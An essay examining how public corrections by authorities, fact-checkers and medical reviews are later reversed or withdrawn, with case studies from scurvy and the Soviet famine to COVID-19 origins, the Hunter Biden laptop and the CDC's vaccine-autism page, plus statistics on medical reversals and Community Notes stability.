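| April 18, 2024 | A report replaces the terms for all such diseases |

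The 2024 report came from a long consultation with experts and four other public health agencies. It dropped the 5-micrometre cutoff and introduced the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of every size. These can spread disease "through the air" either when someone inhales them, which the report calls airborne transmission, or when they land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. The report left open which precautions hospitals should take against each disease.

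The WHO later changed its definition of "airborne", much as astronomers changed their definition of a planet. That might excuse the 2020 post's use of the word, but not its statement that the droplets were too heavy to stay in the air. The reversal also didn't depend only on the WHO's change of wording, since other groups had investigated outbreaks and grown live virus from the air of hospital rooms.

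On March 28 a reasonable reader of the evidence could have been unsure how much the virus spread through the air. The post was both wrong and overconfident, because it presented an open question as settled and the other answer as misinformation. After July 2020 that doubt was much harder to defend, and for more than a year the scientific literature was a better guide than the agency's public advice.

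### Scurvy and the wrong fruit

In the three pandemic years, official opinion at least moved in the right direction. With scurvy it moved the wrong way for decades.

Scurvy, which causes bleeding gums, reopened wounds and eventually death, killed enormous numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of patients a different treatment. The two who received oranges and lemons recovered by far the best, and one was fit for duty in six days. Sailors had discovered the cure several times before. Lind didn't understand why it worked, and according to the James Lind Library, he also recommended vegetables that probably did little good, along with a "rob", or syrup, of citrus juice. He made the syrup by heating the juice for hours, which destroys much of the vitamin C.

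The Royal Navy nevertheless adopted fresh-tasting lemon juice, and in 1799 it ordered all its ships on foreign service to issue the juice daily. *How the Cure for Scurvy was Lost* (2015) quotes figures for scurvy admissions at Haslar, a large naval hospital, which fell from 1,457 in 1780 to a total of two from 1806 to 1810. Other improvements in food and hygiene may have helped, but they are unlikely to explain nearly all of such a large fall.

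Around 1860 the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. People thought that acid cured scurvy, and limes are at least as acidic as lemons, so the change seemed harmless. But the cure is vitamin C, and in animal tests in 1918, the juice of these limes was about a quarter as effective as lemon juice. Storage and processing weakened it further.

An ounce of fresh lemon juice contains about 11 mg of vitamin C. In a wartime experiment in Sheffield, 10 mg a day was enough to prevent and cure scurvy. By this rough arithmetic, the old ration was just sufficient when the juice was fresh. A quarter of 11 mg is less than 3 mg, far too little for a man with no other source.

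At first, hardly anyone noticed that lime juice was weak protection against scurvy. According to BlueSci, steamships had shortened voyages, so most crews reached fresh food before they fell ill. The problem showed mainly on polar expeditions, where men went without fresh vegetables for many months. Scurvy broke out on the British Arctic expedition of 1875, although the crews had taken lime juice through the winter. A naval trial later found the concentrated juice completely ineffective, according to Bark Europa.

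Doctors then looked for another cause. Germ theory was having great success, and many came to believe that scurvy was food poisoning caused by ptomaines, substances that bacteria produce in decaying meat. An expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s seemed to confirm this. The men who wintered on land ate fresh polar bear meat and stayed healthy without lime juice. The crew of their ship took lime juice every day but ate preserved meat, and they got scurvy. In 1900 researchers reported that monkeys fed tainted tinned meat also became ill.

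Reginald Koettlitz, the doctor on the Franz Josef Land expedition, was serving on Robert Falcon Scott's first voyage to the Antarctic in 1902 when he wrote that the benefit of so-called antiscorbutics, the foods supposed to prevent scurvy, was "a delusion". He was an experienced specialist, confident in his correction, and he had good observations to support it. But those observations also fitted an explanation he rejected, that fresh meat contains a little vitamin C while preserved meat and this lime juice contain almost none. Scott's crew got scurvy too, despite careful inspection of their tins, and recovered after eating fresh seal.

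Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich restored the older view by accident. They were studying beriberi and needed a mammal to complement earlier experiments on poultry. They chose guinea pigs, which, like humans but unlike most mammals, can't make vitamin C. Their 1907 paper, *Experimental Studies Relating to Ship-Beri-Beri and Scurvy*, describes 64 animals that lived at least 18 days on nothing but bread, groats or unpeeled grain before dying with changes much like those of human scurvy. Fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented the disease. The animals had eaten no meat, so ptomaines from tainted meat could hardly have been the cause.

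Their result wasn't widely accepted at first, because the idea that something missing from food could cause a disease was still new. In 1911 Edward Atkinson, a doctor on Scott's last expedition, was still telling his companions that bacteria caused scurvy. But other researchers could now measure how well a food protected guinea pigs, which is how they discovered the difference between lemons and limes. By 1932 chemists had isolated vitamin C and shown that it was the substance that prevented scurvy.

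The admiral who ordered lemon juice in 1799 was closer to the truth than the doctor who dismissed it a century later, although the doctor knew far more medicine. Anyone rejecting citrus in 1902 had to weigh the failures of lime juice against the records of hospitals such as Haslar, and a careful reader might have asked why the same remedy had once worked so well. That question was harder to answer because the navy's lemon juice was "often called 'lime juice'", according to a passage quoted in Idle Words (2010). Successes with lemons and failures with limes therefore appeared in print under one name, and nobody could have separated them by reading the conclusions alone.

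## Reversed and withdrawn corrections in political disputes

Unlike Reginald Koettlitz, who had nothing to gain from being wrong about citrus, people who issue corrections in political disputes often stand to gain from the verdict. They may keep their access to officials, for example, or improve a candidate's chances. The gain doesn't always go to the same side. A correction about famine suited the Soviet government, corrections about COVID-19 and a laptop suited American Democrats, and a Republican administration issued a correction about vaccines.

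### The Soviet famine

In March 1933 Gareth Jones, a Welsh journalist and former secretary to the British politician David Lloyd George, walked through villages near Kharkov in Ukraine and found almost no bread. He then left the Soviet Union and told reporters in Berlin that the country was suffering a severe famine. On March 31 the New York Times printed a rebuttal, *Russians Hungry, But Not Starving* (Duranty, 1933), by its Moscow correspondent, Walter Duranty, who had won a Pulitzer Prize the year before. Duranty called Jones's account "a big scare story" and wrote that there was "no actual starvation or deaths from starvation".

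Duranty gave plausible reasons for doubting Jones's report of hunger. Jones had based his judgment on a walk of about forty miles, which Duranty considered a poor sample of such a large country. Duranty also said that he had since questioned Soviet ministries, foreign embassies and British specialists working in the country. He added that foreigners had often predicted the end of Soviet power, and that several of their reports of mutinies and rebellions had turned out to be false. But those false alarms were about the government falling, not about hunger. Duranty was right that the government would survive, but Jones replied that he had never predicted its fall.

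Duranty also conceded much of what he denied. He accepted Jones's description of the villages, and in the same sentence that denied starvation he reported "widespread mortality from diseases due to malnutrition". Most people who die in a famine die of infections that hunger has left them too weak to survive, so the distinction between starvation and these diseases hardly matters. A careful reader could have noticed that the article did not support its headline.

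The newspaper printed Jones's reply in May. According to Spartacus Educational's *1932-33 Soviet Famine*, Jones said he had visited more than twenty villages, and he accused the Moscow correspondents of becoming "masters of euphemism and understatement". He also said that foreign consuls and diplomats had confirmed his account but could not say so publicly. Jones and Duranty both claimed that diplomats supported them, and a reader in New York couldn't check either claim. At least one other witness, Malcolm Muggeridge, had reported the famine in unsigned articles for the Manchester Guardian a few days before Duranty's rebuttal.

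Later evidence overwhelmingly supports Jones. In September 1933 Duranty himself told a British diplomat in Moscow that as many as ten million people might have died, directly or indirectly, from lack of food. The 1937 Soviet census counted millions fewer people than the government had expected, and Stalin suppressed it. Historians have since used Soviet archives, and demographers estimate that about four million people died in Ukraine alone, and millions more in Kazakhstan and Russia. Historians agree that people starved but still disagree about whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a nation.

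The other correspondents in Moscow were in a poor position to correct Duranty. They needed Soviet censors' approval to send their reports, and the trial of a group of British engineers was about to begin. Spartacus Educational's *Gareth Jones* quotes Eugene Lyons of the United Press agency, who later admitted that staying on good terms with the censors during the trial was "a compelling professional necessity". He said that he and his colleagues had agreed to discredit Jones in roundabout phrases. Lyons told this story after he had turned against the Soviet government, which may have affected the details, but the censorship is not in doubt. Several newspapers could have repeated the denial without adding any evidence for it.

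### The origin of COVID-19

Three claims linking the virus to a laboratory circulated in 2020: that somebody had released it deliberately, that scientists had engineered it, and that it had escaped by accident from researchers studying it. The last two can both be true, since an engineered virus can also escape, but evidence against engineering has no bearing on whether a natural virus escaped.

In February 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, pointed out that the outbreak had begun near the Wuhan Institute of Virology and demanded answers from China. The Washington Post described this as a "debunked" conspiracy theory. After the story appeared online, Cotton ranked the possibilities in a series of tweets. He thought a natural origin most likely, followed by an accident during legitimate research. He considered an engineered weapon less likely than either and a deliberate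 release "very unlikely".

That ranking doesn't show what Cotton had implied earlier. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who favours the accident theory, as saying it was irresponsible of Cotton to seem open to the idea of biological warfare in a television interview. A specialist in journalism ethics who watched the same interview found Cotton "pretty nuanced". In May 2021 the Post removed "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" from its article, explaining that "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus".

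USA Today changed its verdict much sooner. In March 2020 it gave a rating of false to the claim that the virus began in a Chinese laboratory, and said there was no evidence for it. According to iMediaEthics' *USA Today changes 'did coronavirus begin in a laboratory?' fact check*, the newspaper revised this to "partly false" one month later. It still rejected the idea that the virus was engineered, but said circumstantial evidence suggested the virus could have escaped through a safety lapse.

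In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that the COVID-19 virus was man-made and that the Chinese government had released it intentionally. In *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, Funke (2020) rated the claim that it was man-made "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's lowest rating, on the grounds that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation. He added that this did not rule out an accident with a virus that researchers were studying. In May 2021 PolitiFact's editors removed the article from their database because more scientists now disputed that manipulation was impossible. They called Yan's claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

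| Outlet | Claim | First verdict | Revised verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Cotton's remarks about the Wuhan laboratory | Debunked conspiracy theory | Origin undetermined |
| USA Today | The virus began in a Chinese laboratory | False | Partly false: not engineered, but an accident is possible |
| PolitiFact | Scientists made the virus in a laboratory | Pants on Fire | Unsupported and in dispute |

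None of the three outlets adopted the opposite verdict, so these corrections were withdrawn, not reversed. PolitiFact's editors withdrew their certainty that the virus had not been engineered. Their note did not change the article's position on an accident, which it had treated as possible from the start.

Ebright said that the reassessments of May 2021 did not follow a scientific discovery, because all the evidence had been available for a year. He was a party to the dispute, but the Post conceded much the same with its phrase "then as now". The mistake was therefore visible in 2020. A genome without signs of engineering can't show where a natural virus first infected a person. USA Today recognised this within a month, but the Post didn't change its headline for fifteen months.

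Most of the evidence found since then favours a natural origin. Two studies in 2022 found that the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan seafood market, including cases with no known connection to it, and that the virus may have passed from animals to people there more than once. Researchers later found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in market samples that also contained the virus. This doesn't prove that the animals were infected, and critics of the clustering evidence say doctors may have looked hardest for cases near the market. In a 2024 survey of 168 virologists and other specialists, respondents on average gave a natural origin a probability of 77% and a research accident 21%.

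In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided viral genetic sequences from many early patients or the laboratories' safety records.

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI (with moderate confidence) and the Department of Energy (with low confidence) favoured a laboratory accident. The CIA, which had been undecided, also came to favour a laboratory accident in January 2025, with low confidence. In the 2023 summary, all of the agencies judged that the virus was not developed as a weapon,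 and almost all judged that it was not genetically engineered.

In April 2025 the White House replaced a government website about COVID-19 with a page that presents a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. Someone who accepted the most prominent verdict at each date would have first thought the leak theory debunked and later thought it proven, though the evidence never justified either conclusion.

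### The Hunter Biden laptop

On October 14, 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that Joe Biden's son Hunter had allegedly abandoned at a repair shop. In one email from 2015, an adviser to the Ukrainian energy company Burisma thanked Hunter for the opportunity to meet his father, then the vice president. Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's personal lawyer, had given the Post a copy of the hard drive.

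Five days later, 51 former intelligence officials published a letter about the emails, writing that the story had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and had no evidence of Russian involvement, but that their experience made them "deeply suspicious". Business Insider's *More than 50 former intel officials signed a public letter* (2020) quoted that phrase the next day.

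An information operation can use real documents. In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole genuine emails from the Democratic Party and released them. The letter mentioned the release of accurate information as one of Russia's methods, so all the emails on the laptop could have been authentic without contradicting the letter.

Politico's headline on the letter called the story "Russian disinfo", and a later House Intelligence Committee report cites that headline in its case against the signers. Disinformation is false, so the headline turned a suspicion about who had supplied the emails into a claim that their contents were false. Democrats used this exaggerated version to dismiss the emails. In a debate on October 22, Biden cited the former officials and called the accusations against him "a Russian plant". Years later, Republicans used the same version to condemn the signers. Republican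 senators wrote, in a letter published by Sen. Lankford's office, that the officials had found the earmarks of Russian "disinformation".

Critics and signers of the Hunter Biden laptop letter agree about what it said, though they disagree about almost everything else in the affair. Waller, in *For pro-Biden intelligence veterans, American politics are just another op*, attacks the signers but notes that they admitted having no proof, "contrary to the fake Politico headline". In The Bulwark's *Trump Is Still Obsessed With the Hunter Biden Laptop Letter*, one of the signers complains that Trump and his supporters distorted their words.

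The signers still deserve some of the blame. They published a suspicion without evidence two weeks before an election, and their wording made the headline likely. Michael Morell, the former acting CIA director who organised the letter, later testified that one of his purposes was to help Biden win. On the day the letter appeared, Trump's director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, said the emails were not part of a Russian disinformation campaign. He had a political interest too, but he could see current intelligence, which most of the signers could not.

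The best-known restrictions on the story came before the letter, so the letter didn't cause them. On October 14, Twitter blocked links to the article, and Facebook limited its spread while waiting for fact-checkers. Twitter changed its policy within two days. The heads of both companies later said restricting the story had been a mistake.

Some of the emails can be checked without trusting anybody involved. Many mail services attach a cryptographic signature to each message they send. The signature becomes invalid if even a word of the message changes, and anyone can check it with a published key. In late October 2020, before the election, the security researcher Robert Graham tested the Burisma adviser's email and found the signature valid, which showed that at least this message was real.

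In 2022 two experts examined a copy of the drive from Hunter Biden's laptop for the Washington Post. They verified nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails. Most of the other files contained nothing they could test, and other people had added material to the drive after Biden gave it up. The experts found no clear sign of tampering but couldn't rule it out. In June 2024, at Biden's trial for illegally buying a gun, prosecutors used data from the laptop, and an FBI agent testified that the laptop was his.

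The claim that the story was disinformation has therefore been reversed as far as anyone can test it, though nobody has authenticated every file in the copies that circulated. No public evidence has appeared to support the separate suspicion that Russia was involved. The authenticated emails also don't show that Joe Biden used his office to help Burisma, the accusation that made them politically important.

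### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. The agency replaced that text on November 19, 2025. CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* now begins by calling the old statement "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that no research has ruled out infant vaccines as a cause. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link, and that the "CDC is now correcting the statement".

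The agency kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk. According to the footnote, quoted by IFLScience, the heading remained only because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor, had voted to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary after Kennedy promised to keep such statements. Swenson (2025) reported that Kennedy had personally ordered the new text. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* cites reports that the agency's career scientists took no part in the change.

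The new page's criticism of the older statement has some merit, because "Vaccines do not cause autism" is a general conclusion that goes beyond direct tests of each product. Researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine very thoroughly for a link to autism, but they haven't tested each of the other infant vaccines separately. The page quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

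The problem is the demand that studies rule out any possible effect, when a study can only limit how large an effect might be. In 2019 Danish researchers found that, among 657,461 children, those who had received the MMR vaccine were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). This result is hard to reconcile with a vaccine that raises the risk by much more than 2%, but no sample is large enough to bring that figure to exactly zero. David Mandell, a psychiatry professor, told FactCheck.org that by the same reasoning pregnant women should stop driving, since nobody has proved that driving doesn't cause autism.

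Scientists have also tested the main explanations for how the other vaccines might cause autism. Critics first blamed thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, then the number of vaccines, and then the small amounts of aluminium added to some vaccines to strengthen the immune response. Salmon says in *Dr. Salmon provides clarity and context for his quotes* that at least 16 rigorous studies have looked at the MMR vaccine, thimerosal or combinations of vaccines, and none found a relationship with autism. In July 2025, another Danish study, of more than 1.2 million children, found no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism.

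The CDC's page cites that last study as a reason for concern, singling out a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium among children born between 2007 and 2018. This figure comes from the study's supplementary material, which explored more than 540 comparisons. If aluminium had no effect, about 5% of these, or 27, should still look statistically significant by chance, and roughly half of those would suggest harm. The main analysis, which the researchers designed to answer the question, found an association in the opposite direction.

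Medical bodies rejected the new text at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that more than 40 high-quality studies involving over 5.6 million people had found no link between vaccines and autism. UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025) reports that a WHO committee met eight days after the change, reviewed 31 studies and again found no causal link. Reuters reported that Kennedy conceded to the New York Times that large studies of the MMR vaccine and of thimerosal had found no link, but said that gaps remained elsewhere.

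The page changed again in July 2026, when the administration needed Cassidy's support for its nominee to lead the CDC. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* (Owermohle, 2026) reports that the health department altered the page and that Cassidy welcomed this as a sign of good faith. The change was small. A new footnote says that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, and it omits the earlier mention of the agreement with Cassidy. Mother Jones' *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (2026) reports that when an interviewer read him the remaining sentence about vaccines, Cassidy admitted that it was not a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation. The page still carried that sentence in September 2026.

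In August President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for the rise in autism. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research programme had by then missed its deadline without producing evidence of a link.

In November 2025, a reader who treated the newest CDC statement as the best guide would have given up a well-supported belief for a misleading one. Readers who tracked either the truth or expert consensus would have kept the old belief, since most experts have not changed their minds. A language model might make the first reader's mistake if it had learned that the most recent official page usually corrects earlier ones.

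Most Americans seem not to have adopted the CDC's revised position on vaccines and autism. International Business Times' *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* describes an August 2026 survey that offered people two statements. In it, 55% chose the paediatricians' position that studies have repeatedly found no credible link, 18% chose the CDC's revised wording, and 27% were unsure.

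### Shared incentives and correlated errors

Agreement among several authorities is a reason for more confidence if they would make different mistakes, but political pressure can push them all into the same one. The reporters in Moscow depended on the same censors. In 2020 American journalists shared a distrust of Trump and his allies, who had spread many false stories. The New York Times journalist David Leonhardt, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, described the early dismissal of the laboratory theory as groupthink made worse by partisan polarization.

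They also shared sources. To show that nobody had manipulated the virus, PolitiFact cited a paper by a group of biologists, a spokeswoman for the WHO and Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease specialist. The two officials were probably relying largely on the same kind of genetic analysis as the paper, which would mean the three sources were not fully independent.

Suppose five authorities each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and a reader starts from even odds. If the authorities' errors are independent and all five agree, the odds that they are right are 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

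Now suppose that on 4% of questions a shared pressure makes all five wrong, and that on the rest each errs independently 6.25% of the time. Each authority is still wrong 10% of the time overall, because 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10. But if they all agree,

odds that they are right = (0.96 × 0.9375⁵) / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625⁵) ≈ 17 to 1.

A single authority already gives odds of 9 to 1, so the other four add very little. With twenty authorities in agreement, the odds fall below 7 to 1, because twenty people judging independently would seldom be unanimous, and their agreement is a reason to suspect pressure. The 4% figure is invented. It may be much lower in most of science, and it could easily be higher on a question that divides political parties.

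Reversing a correction can be as political as making it. Cotton said the press reconsidered the laboratory theory in 2021 because Trump had left office, which is at least plausible given the lack of new evidence at the time. The theory still deserved a second look. At the CDC, a politician who had long opposed vaccines ordered the rewrite, and the department later edited it to help a nominee through a Senate committee. The timing of either change is very little evidence of where the virus came from or whether vaccines cause autism.

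A verdict is evidence only to the extent that the authority would have announced something different if the facts had been different. Suppose officials' superiors want a particular verdict whether or not it is true, so the officials would announce it with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.90 if it is false. The announcement then multiplies the odds that the verdict is true by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which moves a reader from 50% to about 51%.

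Statements that go against the speaker's interests are usually stronger evidence. Duranty had strong reasons to minimise the famine, so what he told the British diplomat is better evidence than what he told his readers. Prosecutors in Joe Biden's own Justice Department relied on the laptop as genuine. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before he became health secretary, which makes his concession about the MMR studies more informative than the doubts he had the CDC publish.

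## How often accepted corrections turn out wrong

No study seems to have measured how often accepted corrections turn out to be wrong. That would require listing every correction issued in a field up to a given year and re-examining each one with better evidence than its authors had. The nearest substitutes are counts of medical practices that failed a trial, systematic reviews that changed their conclusions, and fact-checks that other people disputed. The resulting rates depend heavily on the denominator; in one case, changing it lowers the rate from 7.5% to 0.8%.

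### Established practices that fail a trial

Doctors adopt many treatments before anyone has tested them in a randomised trial, and some of these treatments later fail one. For *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues searched for such failures in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. In 396 of them, a practice already in use proved no better than an older or lesser one, a result they call a medical reversal.

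That is 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of them tested new practices that doctors had not yet adopted. Without those, the rate is 396 of 1,644, or 24%.

In an earlier count, published in 2013, Vinay Prasad and colleagues found a higher rate in the *New England Journal of Medicine* alone. Of 363 articles that tested the standard of care, 146 (40%) contradicted it and 138 (38%) reaffirmed it. The rate in cancer journals is lower. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Doctors had been using the typical failed cancer treatment for at least nine years before the trial. Prasad took part in all three counts, so they rely on many of the same judgments about which practices were established and which had failed.

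In 2005 John Ioannidis examined 45 of the most cited clinical studies that had claimed a treatment worked. Later research had contradicted seven of them (16%), found weaker effects for another seven and confirmed 20. Nobody had seriously retested the other 11. Five of the six studies that had not randomised their patients were contradicted or had overstated the effect, including the Nurses' Health Study, which had reported that oestrogen prevents heart disease.

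These figures show how often accepted medical claims need correcting. In each case, the original claim is that a treatment works, and the correction is a trial that contradicts it. There is much less evidence on how often these trials are themselves wrong.

### When a later review disputes the trial

Both teams collected some of that evidence by looking for a systematic review of each practice before finalising their lists. They removed a practice if the review contradicted the trial.

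| | General journals | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which an established practice failed | 415 | 68 |
| A review agreed with the trial | 209 | 20 |
| A review contradicted the trial | 19 | 4 |
| The review was inconclusive | 109 | 3 |
| The team found no review | 78 | 41 |

Reviews contradicted 4.6% of the trials in the general journals and 5.9% of those in the cancer journals. These are the closest available figures to a rate of overturned corrections. If they accurately measured that rate, about 95% of such corrections would be right.

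This estimate is probably too low, because it counts a trial as right unless a review contradicted it. Yet 45% of the trials in the general journals and 65% of those in the cancer journals had no definite review. Among the trials that had one, reviews contradicted 19 of 228 (8%) in the general journals and 4 of 24 (17%) in the cancer journals. The 17% could easily be half or double that, since it is based on only four contradicted trials.

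The reviews were also imperfect checks. Haslam and colleagues accepted a review only if it included the trial in question, so the trial's own data helped confirm it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues accepted some reviews that left the trial out. Those reviews are more independent, but they may not answer the same question. For example, one trial found that wearable fitness trackers didn't help people lose weight, but the only review the team could find to check it was about whether trackers made people less sedentary.

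Some corrections that survived this process look doubtful. One comes from a British trial that assigned 160,921 women aged about 40 to yearly mammograms or usual care. Its 2006 results showed 17% fewer breast cancer deaths among the women offered mammograms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list the trial as a reversal of the advice to screen women in their forties, and cite a sceptical Cochrane review in support.

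In 2020 the researchers running the trial published a longer follow-up, which found 25% fewer deaths in the first ten years (confidence interval 3% to 42%). In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on screening, recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40. That advice is still debatable because screening also leads to false alarms and unnecessary treatment, but the 2006 result was never good evidence that screening doesn't save lives.

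The trial of nicotine patches for pregnant smokers has the same weakness. About 9.4% of the women given patches stopped smoking, compared with 7.6% of those given a placebo. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.82 to 1.96, so the result is consistent with patches slightly reducing the odds of stopping or nearly doubling them. A trial like this can justify withdrawing a claim that patches work, but it can't justify claiming that they don't.

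### Cochrane reviews that changed their verdict

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, often reviews a question again when new trials appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used these repeat reviews to test whether language models have memorised outdated medical knowledge. They collected 16,501 Cochrane abstracts published between 2000 and January 2024. A language model turned each abstract into a question and classified the reviewers' conclusion as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

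Of the 13,657 questions, Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 at least twice and the rest only once. Among those reviewed more than once, the verdict changed on 512, or one in three, and these questions form a dataset called MedChangeQA.

Most of these changes weren't reversals. The table shows how many questions had each verdict before and after the latest change.

| Verdict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
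| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

Every one of the 512 verdicts changed, so all 237 questions that began with "not enough information" must have ended with a definite answer. Similarly, all 160 that ended with "not enough information" must have begun with a definite answer. The remainder switched between "supported" and "refuted":

512 − 237 − 160 = 115.

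For the 237 questions, researchers had simply learned something new. Vladika and colleagues give the example of long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. In 2011 the reviewers wanted larger trials, and in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little. The 160 questions correspond to withdrawals. Only the 115 are reversals. They make up 7.5% of the questions that Cochrane reviewed more than once and 0.8% of all 13,657 questions.

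Neither percentage is the true error rate. The 7.5% is probably too high for Cochrane reviews in general, because Cochrane is more likely to update a review when new trials have appeared or the old conclusion looks shaky. The 0.8% depends on assuming that all 12,122 verdicts nobody revisited were right. If reviewers would have reversed those at half the rate of the revisited ones, the overall figure would be about 4%.

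The denominator also includes verdicts that could not be reversed, because "not enough information" has no opposite. In the full dataset, 58% of verdicts are definite. If the same share of the 1,535 questions had a definite verdict before their latest review, about 895 did, and 13% of those verdicts were reversed.

A "refuted" verdict is the closest of the three to a correction. Reviewers later reversed or withdrew 123 "refuted" verdicts, but the published totals don't show how many were reversed rather than withdrawn, or how many others survived a second review.

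The classification is fairly reliable. Two annotators checked a random sample of 100 verdicts from the full dataset and agreed with 92. A common error was to confuse "refuted" with "not enough information". The annotators then checked all 512 changed verdicts by hand. But nobody reported checking the other 1,023 re-reviewed questions by hand, so the dataset may have missed some changes.

Outright reversals also seem to be uncommon in clinical guidelines, at least in gastroenterology. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared successive editions of guidelines on 129 topics from 1990 to 2019. They found 11 cases, in 10 of the guidelines, in which a society came to advise against something it had once recommended and did not recommend a replacement. Each guideline makes many recommendations, so the rate per recommendation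 must be far below 10/129, or 8%.

Even 11 is too high a count of separate discoveries. Two of the reversals concern the same drug, pentoxifylline, which American and European societies each recommended for severe alcoholic hepatitis and then dropped. In another, a society of endoscopists told doctors to protect some patients' hearts by giving them antibiotics before a procedure, then told doctors to stop. Both times it followed a guideline from the American Heart Association.

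### Fact-checks and Community Notes

PolitiFact and USA Today both changed ratings they had given to claims about the origin of COVID-19, but nobody seems to have counted how often fact-checkers do this. Researchers have instead compared the ratings that different organisations gave to the same claim, though few claims allow this. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations, and only 6% overlapped with a claim that another organisation had checked. The paper also summarises three earlier comparisons.

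| Fact-checkers | Overlapping claims | Same verdict at first comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 97 (68%) |
| PolitiFact and Snopes | 749 | 521 (70%) |

Much of the disagreement between fact-checkers comes from their rating scales, since one may call a claim "false" and another "mostly false". In *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe their review of the 228 claims on which PolitiFact and Snopes seemed to conflict. The main article, *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), reports that one real conflict remained after they allowed for minor differences in the ratings.

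When two organisations contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so a single conflict among 749 claims proves only one error. The other 748 agreements are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because fact-checkers often rely on the same sources.

Amateurs and professionals disagree more. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared Twitter (now X) users who wrote their own fact-checks with users who replied to posts with links to professional ones. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed on 80% of the posts that both had checked. They agreed much more often on posts considered misleading than on posts considered accurate.

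The first group's programme, Community Notes, publishes its data, so researchers can see what happens to each note over time. Volunteers write notes about posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note under the post if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To identify such notes, X's algorithm fits this model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

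If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their support, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X recalculates the scores as new ratings arrive, so a displayed note can later disappear.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes (30%) later lost their helpful status. Notes about health and politics were more likely than others to lose it, while notes about science and economics were less likely.

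*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) followed 6,757 posts for 48 hours after a note on them was first rated helpful. During that time, the notes' status changed again on 21% of the posts. Among posts whose notes lost the helpful rating, about two-thirds of the views came while the note was still rated helpful.

These findings don't show that 30% of displayed notes were wrong. An earlier paper, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), examined 44,664 notes that raters had initially found helpful, and also found that about 30% lost that status. All of those went back to "needs more ratings" and none ended up as "not helpful", so they are withdrawn corrections. The earlier paper called the status of these notes "highly stable", while Chuai and colleagues treat almost the same percentage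 as a sign of weakness.

Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that X no longer lets such notes earn the helpful status they need to be displayed. X made this change because raters often thought that accurate posts didn't need a note. As a result, nearly all the notes users see call a post misleading. If one of these notes is wrong, X can remove it but won't display a note saying that the post is not misleading.

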